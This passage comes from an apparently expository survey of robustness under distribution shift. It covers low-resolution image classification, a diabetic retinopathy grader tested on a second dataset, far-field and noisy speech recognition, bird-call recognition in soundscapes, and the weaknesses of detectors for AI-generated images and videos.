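| 16 | 0.5% | 28.1% |

Removing the first 92% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Reducing the resolution from 64 to 32 pixels lowered it by another 11.7 points, and going from 32 to 16 lowered it by another 25.4. In all the models, accuracy first declined at 64 pixels and fell much more steeply below 32.

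Even the smallest images retain some information about their subject. On 16-pixel photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, EVA-B/16's top prediction was correct for 51.8% of images, and the correct breed was among its top five predictions for 84.7%. Random guessing would give 2.7% and 13.5%.

Larger models were more robust on average, but design mattered too. CLIP comes both as a transformer and as a ResNet, an older type of network that applies small filters across the picture. At 16 pixels, the largest ResNet, with 623 million parameters, kept an average of 12% of its accuracy on full-size images. A transformer with 150 million parameters kept 21%, and one with 428 million kept 26%.

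The amount of pretraining data was only weakly related to robustness. SigLIP, pretrained on 10 billion image-text pairs, and M2-Encoder, pretrained on 6 billion, did worse than several models pretrained on far less data. Models pretrained on DataComp-1B generally beat those pretrained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. Pathak and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they inferred this without measuring quality or analysing the datasets in detail.

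Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task, made the ALBEF and BLIP model families less robust, since the fine-tuned versions kept less of their accuracy on aircraft and satellite pictures. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model with large-scale pretraining gives more robustness than training a new one from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because the first compares fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning.

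Models that take larger inputs were also less robust. On 16-pixel images, the 224-pixel version of the 428-million-parameter CLIP transformer kept 25.7% of its accuracy, and the 336-pixel version kept 24.4%. This is probably because the image has to be enlarged 21 times per side for the 336-pixel version instead of 14, so it looks even less like the training images.

These experiments simulate low resolution by shrinking sharp pictures. A distant security camera would probably also add noise, motion blur and compression. Pathak and colleagues tested only a handful of real low-resolution images, too few to estimate accuracy.

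### Relative robustness and near-random models

The percentages of accuracy kept are values of a measure called relative robustness. If A_full is a model's accuracy on full-size images and A_n is its accuracy at n pixels a side, then

γ_n = 1 − (A_full − A_n) / A_full = A_n / A_full

The share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps on damaged images equals 1 minus the relative drop in accuracy, and it can be higher for a model that is less accurate on those images. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) found this in a task where models match points on similar objects in two pictures. Under difficult conditions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 performed best in absolute terms, but DINOv2 kept 92% of its normal performance, compared with 88% for Stable Diffusion.

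A worse problem appears when a model can hardly do the task at all. One version of ALBEF identified 2.7% of the pictures in a dataset of 100 aircraft types. At 16 pixels it got 1.0% right, the same as guessing. Its relative robustness was

1.0 / 2.7 = 37%

EVA-B/16, which is far more accurate, had an average relative robustness of 38% at that resolution. The ALBEF model's accuracy on aircraft had fallen to chance, but its score was almost the same because guessing still gets some images right.

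Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a factor that is close to 0 for models near chance:

Γ_n = γ_n × (1 − e^(−200 E²)), where E = A_full − 1/C

C is the number of classes, so E is how far the model's full-size accuracy exceeds guessing. For the ALBEF model, E is 0.017 and the corrected score is about 2%. The correction is weaker when there are few classes. On satellite pictures with ten classes, where guessing is right 10% of the time, another ALBEF model got 17.4% right at full size and 17.3% at 16 pixels. Its relative robustness was 99%, and its corrected score was still 66%.

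Averaging the scores across datasets also has a weakness. The simple average ranked the 66 backbones almost exactly as ImageNet alone would (a rank correlation of 0.99), but its ranking correlated only weakly with the one for satellite images (0.26). Pathak and colleagues propose an average that gives unusual datasets more weight, which raised the correlation with the satellite ranking to 0.49. They recommend it for comparing models rather than for estimating how much accuracy a model keeps, because the weights make that estimate poor.

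### LR-TK0

*LR0.FM* also proposes a repair, LR-TK0, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adds a small set of trainable numbers to the tokens before every layer. Training works as follows:

1. An image generator, PixArt-α, produces 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions. None of them come from the 15 test datasets.
2. The software shrinks each picture to random sizes between 16 and 128 pixels.
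3. The original model processes the full-size picture, and its output becomes the target.
4. The model with the added numbers processes both the full-size and the small pictures. Training adjusts only the added numbers, so that both outputs come close to the target.

The procedure needs no class labels. At 16 pixels, it raised average accuracy from 28.1% to 31.3% for EVA-B/16 and from 23.4% to 30.2% for a similar MetaCLIP model. At 32 pixels, the two models gained 0.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. Their accuracy on full-size images fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

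The errors that the improved model avoids on the same 16-pixel pictures were mismatch loss. EVA-B/16 loses 41.5 points of accuracy between full size and 16 pixels, and at least 3.2 of those points are mismatch loss. The other 38.3 could be either kind.

Two further tests fit the idea that low resolution mainly disrupts the early layers. The unmodified EVA-B/16 had an average relative robustness of 38.0% at 16 pixels. This rose to 42.4% with the added numbers from the first layer onwards, but only to 38.4% with them only after the last layer. Retraining the last four layers without any added numbers lowered it to 31.1%.

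Pathak and colleagues also tried super-resolution, in which a separate program generates a sharper version of the image before it is classified. This lowered accuracy in their test, from 25.0% for EVA-B/16 on 16-pixel images with plain enlargement to between 8.8% and 20.9% with five super-resolution programs. The programs had to fill in missing detail, and on unfamiliar subjects they often filled it in incorrectly.

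When an image lacks the detail a model needs, a second image of the same subject can sometimes provide it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Segmentation of Medial Temporal Lobe Subregions*, trained models to outline parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In the training set, 47 of 50 scanned regions were of high quality, but in the test set 113 of 344 were poor. Li and colleagues write that poor scans lack the anatomical information that experts or models would need. A model given only the main type of scan drew the regions too small on poor images, while a model also given other types of scan of the same brain produced more consistent results. The test scans had no expert outlines, so the evidence is indirect and comes partly from comparing repeated scans of the same people.

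### A retinopathy grader on a second dataset

In practice, image quality seldom changes alone. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4, and patients with grade 2 or above need a referral to a specialist. They trained the model on 2,930 images from APTOS, a public dataset, and tested it on 366 other APTOS images and 1,744 images from a second dataset, Messidor-2.

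For detecting cases that need referral, the results were:

| | APTOS | Messidor-2 | Messidor-2 with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 35.0% | 67.6% |
| False-positive rate | 6.1% | 3.4% | 22.3% |

On Messidor-2, the model missed 297 of 457 true cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, was about 35%. It assigned grade 0 to 86% of the images, although only 58% were grade 0.

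Some of this failure comes from a misplaced threshold. The model estimates the probability that an image needs referral, and the best threshold was 0.187 on APTOS but 0.007 on Messidor-2. Many diseased eyes in Messidor-2 therefore got tiny probabilities that were still higher than those of most healthy eyes. Boumeshed and colleagues chose new thresholds using labelled Messidor-2 images and tested them on other images from the same dataset. The model then missed about 150 cases instead of 297, but its false alarms rose from 44 to about 290.

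On APTOS, the lower AUC shows that the model had also become worse at ranking the images, so no threshold could fully restore the results. The five-grade results also recovered only partly. Agreement with the reference grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.873 to 0.455, and new cut-offs between the grades raised it to 0.583.

Mismatch can also lower the AUC. In one experiment, the training images had gone through a step that evens out local contrast. When Boumeshed and colleagues left out this step for Messidor-2, the same model's AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.750, and its sensitivity fell from 35.0% to 21.9%. The step cannot add evidence of disease, so the difference is mismatch loss.

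Noisier images are not an obvious explanation for the rest of the drop. By a standard measure of sharpness, the Messidor-2 pictures were sharper than the APTOS ones after resizing. The two datasets differ in several other ways:

- Cameras: APTOS images come from many clinics and cameras, while Messidor-2 used one type of camera. The model is sensitive to colour, and swapping the red and blue channels reduced its agreement on Messidor-2 from 0.455 to 0.074.
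- Patients: grade 4, the most severe, makes up 24% of the referral cases in the APTOS test set and 8% of those in Messidor-2. Severe cases are usually easier to spot, but this cannot explain everything, because the model also recognised far fewer of the grade 2 images (19%, down from 83%).
- Grading: three retina specialists appear to have agreed on the Messidor-2 grades, whereas APTOS used another process. Of 221 pairs of near-identical images in the APTOS training set, 52 had two different grades.

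Boumeshed and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Chance in training also had a large effect. Four training runs used the same settings but different random starting points. Agreement on APTOS stayed between 0.873 and 0.893, but on Messidor-2 it ranged from 0.327 to 0.455, and sensitivity ranged from 16% to 35%. The headline figures come from the run with the highest agreement and sensitivity on Messidor-2. The run with the highest agreement on APTOS had the lowest agreement on Messidor-2.

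## Background noise and distance in sound recordings

Speech can be tested in the same controlled way as photographs, because the words the talker reads are the same at any distance. Bird recognition has fewer controlled tests, and its main benchmarks compare recordings that differ in several ways at once.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and reverberation

The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (power of the wanted sound / power of the background)

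At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the wanted sound has 100 times the power of the background. At 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Below 0 dB the background is stronger.

Distance lowers the signal-to-noise ratio because sound spreads out as it travels. In open air, the sound level drops by about 6 dB with each doubling of distance, while the background at the microphone stays the same. A bird call that is 20 dB above the background at 10 metres is therefore about 8 dB above it at 40 metres and 4 dB below it at 160 metres. High frequencies fade faster. *The impact of environmental factors in birdsong acquisition using automated recorders* reports that when researchers broadcast the calls of kiwis and other New Zealand birds in a forest, frequencies above 6 to 8 kHz were already very weak at 20 metres.

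Indoors, a more distant microphone also picks up relatively more reverberation, the echoes that reach it after bouncing off walls and furniture. Sound that comes straight from the talker weakens with distance, while the echoes are about equally strong throughout a room. A standard measure of reverberation is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. After 0.2 seconds, when the next syllable is already under way, a syllable has faded by 40 dB in a room where that time is 0.3 seconds, but by only 13 dB where it is 0.9 seconds.

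### Word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, software lines up its transcript with the words actually spoken, using the fewest possible edits. The word error rate is then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words spoken. For example:

- spoken: please turn the heating down before you leave tonight
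- transcript: please turn the eating down before leave tonight okay

The transcript has "eating" instead of "heating", lacks "you" and adds "okay". That makes three errors in nine words, a word error rate of 33%.

The word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not increase N, the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn it off" and the transcript is "thank you thank you thank you", three of the six words count as substitutions and three as insertions, so the rate is 6/3 = 200%. An empty transcript would score 100%, since all three spoken words would count as deletions.

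*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports a much more extreme case, in which OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper repeated itself so often on one recording that its word error rate was above 2,100%. A few such clips can dominate an average, so the paper caps each clip's rate at 100%.

A lower word error rate doesn't always mean a more useful transcript. *Mega-ASR* (2026) gives the example of a distant recording for which Qwen3-ASR returned no text and scored 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced fluent text unrelated to the original and scored 86.1%, presumably because a few common words matched. With a blank transcript, the user would at least have seen that the transcription had failed. The paper's own system transcribed the clip without error, so the recording still contained enough information to recover the words.

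### FFASR

In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) built a controlled test of far-field speech, which is speech recorded at a distance from the microphone. Fifteen people read English sentences in a chamber with almost no echo, producing 889 usable recordings. Software then simulated how these would sound in 14 furnished rooms, with the microphone about 4 metres from the talker on average. The software also added one or two background sound sources and the microphone's own hiss.

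The test has nine conditions, which share the same sentences, talkers and pool of background sounds. One is the original echo-free speech, called near field. Three have a stationary talker at different signal-to-noise ratios, three have a moving talker, and two compare a real office with a simulated one. For the 15 leading systems, the near-field and stationary results were:

| Condition | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean word error rate | Range across systems |
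|---|---|---|---|
| Near field | No added noise | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| High | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Mid | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Low | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |

The systems scored within 2 points of each other in the near field but almost 29 points apart at the low signal-to-noise ratio, so near-field scores hardly distinguish systems that perform very differently in noise.

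The step from near field to the high ratio adds both room echo and background noise. The later steps come closer to testing noise alone. However, Saini and colleagues sorted the clips by the ratio they measured after simulating each scene, and a more distant talker tends to give a lower ratio, so the low-ratio clips may also have more echo. The published distances and echo times are for all the clips together, so they don't show whether the low-ratio clips have more echo.

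One system had an error rate of 28.4% at the low ratio, so information loss can account for an error rate of at most 28.4% on those clips. On average, at least 12.9 percentage points of the leading systems' error rate were therefore avoidable.

Two small versions of Whisper, which have word error rates below 10% on clean speech, reached 117% and 137% at the low signal-to-noise ratio. Where the audio contained only noise or very faint sound, they produced repeated phrases or entire made-up sentences. Not all compressed versions of larger models failed this badly. They matched the other systems on speech recorded close to the microphone but fell furthest behind in noise.

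A moving talker raised the mean error rate by 1.3 points at the high ratio, 2.7 at the mid ratio and 2.2 at the low one. Saini and colleagues had expected the largest increase at the low ratio. They suggest that noise already causes most of the errors there and hides the effect of movement, but they did not test this explanation.

These results are useful only if the simulated rooms resemble real ones. To check, Saini and colleagues measured the echoes in an office with bare brick walls, then with furniture, and then with sound-absorbing panels. They added either the measured echoes or simulated ones to the clean speech. The mean error rate was 29.0% with the measured echoes and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For individual systems, the difference averaged 1.7 points, though it reached 12.7 points for the less robust ones. One office is weak evidence for rooms in general, and several of the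 researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulation software.

### Replayed speech in a real room

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested commercial and open systems on recordings from a real room. They used 100 audiobook sentences from VOiCES, a collection whose creators replayed speech in a room and recorded it with distant microphones. Each sentence comes in four versions: the clean original, a far-microphone recording in a quiet room, and two more with either a television or babble (several people talking) in the background. Six of the systems had these word error rates:

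| System | Clean | Far microphone | Far, with television | Far, with babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.3% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 50.9% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 19.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

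Unlike the first step in FFASR, this test separates the effect of the room from that of added noise. Across all systems, the far microphone alone added 1 to 10 points, and babble added another 31 to 85. The type of noise also mattered. Television noise added 2.6 points for Zoom and 40 for Deepgram.

Most of the errors in babble were missing words, whereas most of the small Whisper models' errors in FFASR were extra words. Deepgram left out 93.5% of the words and added almost none. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 babble clips.

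Software that processes the audio before it reaches the recogniser can also cause errors. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper Large V3 in a second set-up that discarded any audio it classed as silence. With the far microphone in a quiet room, the word error rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The two set-ups also divided the audio differently, which may explain part of the increase.

### People and recognisers on the same recordings

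De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe clean speech and speech with background noise at −2.5 to 10 dB, and ran several recognisers on the same material:

| | Clean word error rate | Noisy word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% |
| wav2vec2 | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% |

QuartzNet and the human listeners were about equally accurate on clean speech, but QuartzNet made almost three times as many errors in noise. Most of those errors were avoidable, since Parakeet's error rate on the same noisy recordings was 5.0%. The human score would have been a poor estimate of the unavoidable error, because two of the recognisers did much better than the listeners.

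Parakeet's advantage may not all come from its training on noisy speech. It has 600 million parameters, compared with QuartzNet's 19 million, and it can use the surrounding words to predict an unclear one. Speech-enhancement software, which is meant to remove the noise first, made both the human listeners and Parakeet less accurate.

The signal-to-noise ratio can be a poor predictor of recognition errors on recordings from everyday use. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) tested recognisers on recordings from a poetry archive and found that the ratio did not appear to explain the recognisers' error rates. Overlapping voices and unintelligible passages in otherwise clear recordings accounted for some of the worst scores. A single ratio for a whole recording can easily miss such passages.

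### Bird calls played at known distances

*Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) cites an experiment by Pérez-Granados, who broadcast calls of three species 10 to 150 metres from recorders and ran BirdNET on the audio. BirdNET's average recall, the share of calls it identified, was 92.2% at distances up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond that. Because the calls were the same at each distance, differences in species mix or training labels can't explain the drop. The type of recorder made no significant difference.

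Greater distance lowers the signal-to-noise ratio and removes high frequencies, so this experiment measures the combined effect of both changes. It doesn't show how many of the missed calls a better classifier could have found. *Detection Range of Acoustic Monitoring Devices in an Open Grassland Ecosystem* suggests that many distant calls are hard even for people to find. People who checked the recordings from 6,048 broadcasts of six species could not confirm 70.2% of the calls. Software might detect some calls that people cannot, so this percentage doesn't directly measure information loss.

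### BirdSet

BirdSet is a public benchmark that tests how well classifiers trained on focal recordings identify birds in soundscapes. Its largest training set has about 528,000 recordings of 9,734 species from Xeno-Canto. The seven test sets come from fixed field microphones, and their labels give the time of each call. Rauch and colleagues divided this audio into five-second segments, which may contain zero, one or several species.

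The model with the highest average AUC was a ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network that they applied to spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time. Its results were:

| Test set | Species | Labelled calls per segment | AUC | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 132 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 36% |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 89 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 45% |
| Hawai'i | 25 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 44% |
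| High Sierra Nevada | 21 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 52% |
| NBP | 51 | 9.8 | 0.92 | 64% |
| New York State | 81 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Sierra Nevada | 56 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 65% |

Top-1 accuracy measures how often the model's first choice is one of the species calling in the segment. ConvNeXt averaged 51%, with an average AUC of 0.85. Google's bird classifier Perch had almost the same AUC, 0.84, but a top-1 accuracy of 61%, according to DBD-research-group's *BirdSet Leaderboard*. The two measures can rank models differently because AUC compares a model's scores for one species across segments, while top-1 accuracy compares its scores for all species within one segment.

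Rauch and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Peruvian and Hawaiian sets to overlapping calls and to local background sounds that are rare in the training data. They did not test these explanations separately. NBP, the smallest set, has almost ten labelled calls per segment and the second-highest AUC, so a large number of calls does not by itself make a set hard. But many of those calls could be repeated calls from one bird, which would be easier to identify than several species at once.

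### Separating the changes in bird recordings

The BirdSet results do not show how much accuracy the models lost, because the main comparison has no matching test on focal recordings. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *BIRB*, tested the same models on both kinds of recording. In their task, the software receives up to 16 focal recordings of a species and ranks all the clips in a collection by how similar they are. With 16 examples, a small version of the Conformer network had these AUCs:

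| Region | Focal recordings | Soundscapes |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Hawai'i | 0.93 | 0.77 |

At least five things can contribute to this gap in accuracy: background noise, distance from the microphone, overlapping species, weak labels (ones that apply to a whole file) and a different mix of classes.

Hamer and colleagues isolated the effect of class mix in a separate experiment. They trained a model on Xeno-Canto recordings, then tested it on three sets:

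1. other Xeno-Canto recordings with the same mix of species as the training set
2. Xeno-Canto recordings with the mix of species found in soundscapes from Pennsylvania
3. the Pennsylvania soundscapes themselves

The difference between the first two sets comes from the class mix, and the difference between the last two comes from everything else. The class mix had the smaller effect, but it would probably matter more for the share of alarms that are false, which AUC does not measure.

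The gap and its causes also varied by species. The chestnut-sided warbler had no gap. Hamer and colleagues attribute the American goldfinch's gap to the change in recordings and the scarlet tanager's to the change in class mix.

Species that are missing from the training data could also lower a model's scores. To rule this out, Rauch and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each test site, using only recordings of the species found there. With this training, ConvNeXt's average AUC was 0.83, slightly below the 0.85 it reached when trained on all species. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses the same site-specific training sets so that unseen species cannot affect its results.

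Weak labels can be very inaccurate when software applies them to individual sounds. *Unsupervised classification to improve the quality of a bird song recording dataset* (2023) compared such labels with manual annotations of focal recordings. For 16 of the 44 species, more than half of the automatic labels were wrong. Nobody has measured how much of the gap in BIRB comes from weak labels. Errors in the training labels could lower the scores on both kinds of recording. Errors in the labels of the focal test clips, which also come from whole files, would lower only the focal score and make the gap look smaller.

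The effects of the other three changes have not been separated. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the soundscapes differ from the Xeno-Canto recordings in noise, distance and overlapping species, but also in microphones, locations and label quality. The playback tests isolate distance for a few species, but they do not measure how much distance contributes to the gap in BIRB or BirdSet. Researchers could separate the effects by adding noise, distance and other birds to the same focal recordings one at a time, much as Saini and colleagues did with speech.

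## Detectors trained on laboratory-made examples

For some tasks, developers create training examples instead of collecting existing ones. To train a detector of AI-made images, they run a few image generators and collect the output. To train a monitor for conversations with a chatbot, they can ask a language model to write the conversations. These examples are easy to label because the developers know what they asked for. But examples made in the same way tend to share accidental features, such as a file format or length, and a detector can learn those instead of the features it is meant to detect.

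### Pixel traces and file formats

Many image generators work on a small grid and enlarge it in steps. The enlarging layers leave regular patterns that photographs lack, and von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, describe a whole family of detectors that look for them. In a much simplified case, the last step doubles the width of a row by repeating each pixel:

100, 100, 120, 120, 90, 90, 110, 110

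The differences between neighbours are 0, 20, 0, −30, 0, 20 and 0. A photograph is unlikely to have a zero in every second place, so a detector could recognise this generator almost perfectly. But if a website halves the picture's width by averaging each pair of pixels, the row becomes 100, 120, 90, 110. The differences are then 20, −30 and 20, with no zeros, although the picture looks the same.

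Real generators leave fainter patterns because later layers process the enlarged grid. Platforms also compress uploaded pictures, which can remove the patterns. These pixel patterns therefore resemble the fragile feature in the earlier two-feature example, which was the better predictor on clean data but almost useless on noisy data.

File formats can mislead a detector too. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real pictures in training sets are mostly JPEGs, which use lossy compression, while the generated ones are mostly PNGs, which don't. A detector can then score well in the laboratory by recognising JPEG compression.

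### Political deepfakes

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early benchmark of fakes collected from the web. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar benchmark for politics, with 232 images and 173 videos posted on social media since 2018. Outside sources had verified each one as real or fake. Most of the images were 720p or 480p, probably because platforms shrink uploads.

Lin and colleagues compared the frequencies in these images with those in laboratory datasets and found differences in both the fake and the real pictures. A common laboratory source of real faces consists of sharp 1,024-pixel PNG portraits, whereas the real political images were often heavily compressed. A detector trained in the laboratory therefore has to classify real and fake images that both differ from its training examples.

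The best AUC among twelve academic detectors was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. The image figure is imprecise because, judging by the published percentages, these detectors scored only 15 real images. Three detectors from a US government programme had image AUCs between 0.30 and 0.57. Four commercial tools reached at least 0.94 on images, but the best commercial result on video was 0.78.

That last result came from Hive Moderation, but at its standard threshold the tool missed 93 of 141 fake videos. Accuracy is misleading here because 86% of the images were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been 86% accurate.

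General-purpose AI models did well too. GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that web search may help such models. If so, part of their advantage could come from finding a fact-checker's verdict, which wouldn't exist yet for a new fake.

### LAION-Mobile

Von Stryk and Keuper studied false alarms on ordinary photographs. From a public index of web images, they selected 935,399 whose metadata named a smartphone as the camera, after removing screenshots, drawings and other non-photographs. They ran eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them on a sample of 9,115 photographs, except for one slow detector, which they ran on 738. They used the original trained weights where available.

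This collection contains only real photographs, so von Stryk and Keuper measured AUC and detection rates on 10,000 images from the NTIRE 2026 challenge, a mixture of real pictures and recent AI-made ones. No detector had an AUC above 0.62, and five had AUCs significantly below 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best detector found 13.5% of the fakes. At 1%, the best found 3.8%.

The false-alarm rate on phone photographs depended heavily on how they set the threshold. They used the point at which a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real pictures, and located it once on images from an older generator and once on the NTIRE images. Five detectors looked safe with the older threshold:

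| Detector | Published AUC | NTIRE AUC | Phone photos flagged, old threshold | Phone photos flagged, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.97 | 0.52 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 1.00 | 0.47 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.46 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

With the old threshold, UnivFD flagged almost no phone photographs, but it also missed almost all the NTIRE fakes. Lowering the threshold to catch more fakes made it flag 39% of the real photographs. No choice of threshold can fix this, because the scores of real and generated pictures overlap too much.

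One proposed cause is that newer phones use neural networks to merge several exposures and remove noise, which could leave traces like those of an image generator. The data did not support this for most detectors. Only two flagged more photographs from phones with heavy processing, while four flagged fewer. But the collection is a weak test of current phones, because only 212 of its photographs are known to come from phones released in 2021 or later.

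### Crisis videos

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, started from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip and a text description to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. They put every clip, real or fake, through the same video encoder so that detectors could not tell them apart by their encoding.

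Seven conventional detectors had these average results. The published AUCs come from other test sets, so the comparison is only a rough one:

| Detector | Published AUC | AUC, open-source generators | AUC, commercial generators | Detection at 5% false positives, open-source | Detection at 5% false positives, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReStraV | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| ForgeLens | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 18.3% | 9.7% |
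| UnivFD | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| DeCoF | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| CNNSpot | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| D3 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| NPR | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Flagging 5% of all videos at random would also detect 5% of the fakes, so most of these detectors were no better than chance at that setting. Their published scores did not reliably predict which would do best. For the six detectors with published results on the same test set, the rank correlation between their published AUCs and the new ones was 0.26.

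An AUC well below 0.5 means that a detector's scores help separate real videos from generated ones but tend to rank them in the wrong order. When Liang and colleagues had one generator work from text alone, without a real first frame, CNNSpot's AUC was 0.16. Reversing its scores would have given 0.84. At least part of the error on that test was therefore mismatch loss, although the useful difference might be in picture quality and have nothing to do with how the videos were made. Human reviewers also found evidence that the conventional detectors missed, labelling 60% of the fakes and 23% of the real clips as generated.

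Skyra, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to detect fake videos, learned an accidental feature from its training data, where ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a video was fake. Skyra receives 16 frames from a video, each with a time stamp. One version detected 34% of the fakes from a generator called Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, but 96% when nearly all lasted about five seconds. Skyra's detection rate was 49 percentage points higher for fakes that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other fakes. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time stamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the gap fell to 1.5 points.

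Without the time stamps, Skyra's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake videos) fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. Guessing gives 50%, so most of Skyra's advantage over guessing on these videos had come from the time stamps.

### Separating compression from new generators

A picture on social media may come from a generator the detector wasn't trained on, and the platform may also have compressed it. To measure the effect of compression alone, a test has to keep the generator fixed and process real and fake pictures in the same way.

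Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, met only the first condition. They work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company, and tested six detectors on face swaps. On swaps made with the program SimSwap, a detector called SBI had an AUC of 0.96, which fell to 0.86 when they compressed the fakes as JPEGs at quality 75 and to 0.39 when they shrank them to at most 128 pixels. But they didn't process the real photographs, so detectors could use the processing itself to identify fakes. That is probably why the AUC of another detector, MAT, rose from 0.80 to 0.88 after compression.

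Liang and colleagues processed both classes. They took 150 real clips with their matching fakes and imitated what happens as a video spreads online: re-encoding, half the resolution, eight frames per second and a news badge in the picture. For two versions of Skyra, each with time stamps and with frame numbers, and another fine-tuned detector called BusterX++, the average results were:

| Processing | Fakes detected | False-positive rate |
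|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 27% |
| Re-encoding | 29.9% | 21% |
| Re-encoding and news badge | 14.0% | 12% |
| All four steps | 1.4% | 7% |

A stricter threshold would lower both columns, and some of the change looks like the effect of one. But after all four steps, the detectors flagged real videos more often than fake ones, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart. Re-encoding at half the resolution cut detection to 7.9%. The badge covers little of the picture and destroys almost no evidence, so its effect is probably mismatch loss.

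The same processing lowered the average AUC of the seven conventional detectors only from 0.51 to 0.47, because they were already close to guessing on the unprocessed clips. The processing therefore can't explain why the detectors did so much worse than in their published tests. New generators are a likely reason, but the crisis footage and the real first frames were also unusual for these detectors.

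Xu and colleagues tested file formats on still images. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test sets and used four versions of each: the original, a JPEG, a WebP (another compressed format) and one that imitated three rounds of reposting on social media. They then paired every version of the real images with every version of the generated ones, for 16 combinations.

If a detector ignored format, swapping the format versions of the real and fake images would barely change its AUC. For eight of the ten trained detectors in this test, the swap changed AUC by an average of 6 to 36 points. NPR, which looks at relations between neighbouring pixels, had an AUC of 0.13 in its worst pairing. Real and fake images often differ in format on ordinary benchmarks, so a format-sensitive detector's score there can greatly overstate or understate its ability to detect fakes.

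The full 24 sets give a rougher idea of the effect of new generators. Seven are standard benchmarks, nine contain mostly images from the web and social media, and eight contain output from recent generators. Eight of the eleven trained detectors had a lower average AUC on the recent generators than on the web images, so new generators seem to be at least as large a problem as platform processing for most detectors, although the sets also differ in subject matter.

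### Detectors that hold up better

Several detectors from 2026 do much better than the ones in LAION-Mobile. Xu and colleagues report these AUCs, with the last column giving the worst of the 16 format pairings:

| Detector | Standard | Web and social media | Recent generators | Worst format pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (2023) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| DDA (2025) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
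| OmniAID (2026) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CuRe (2026) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
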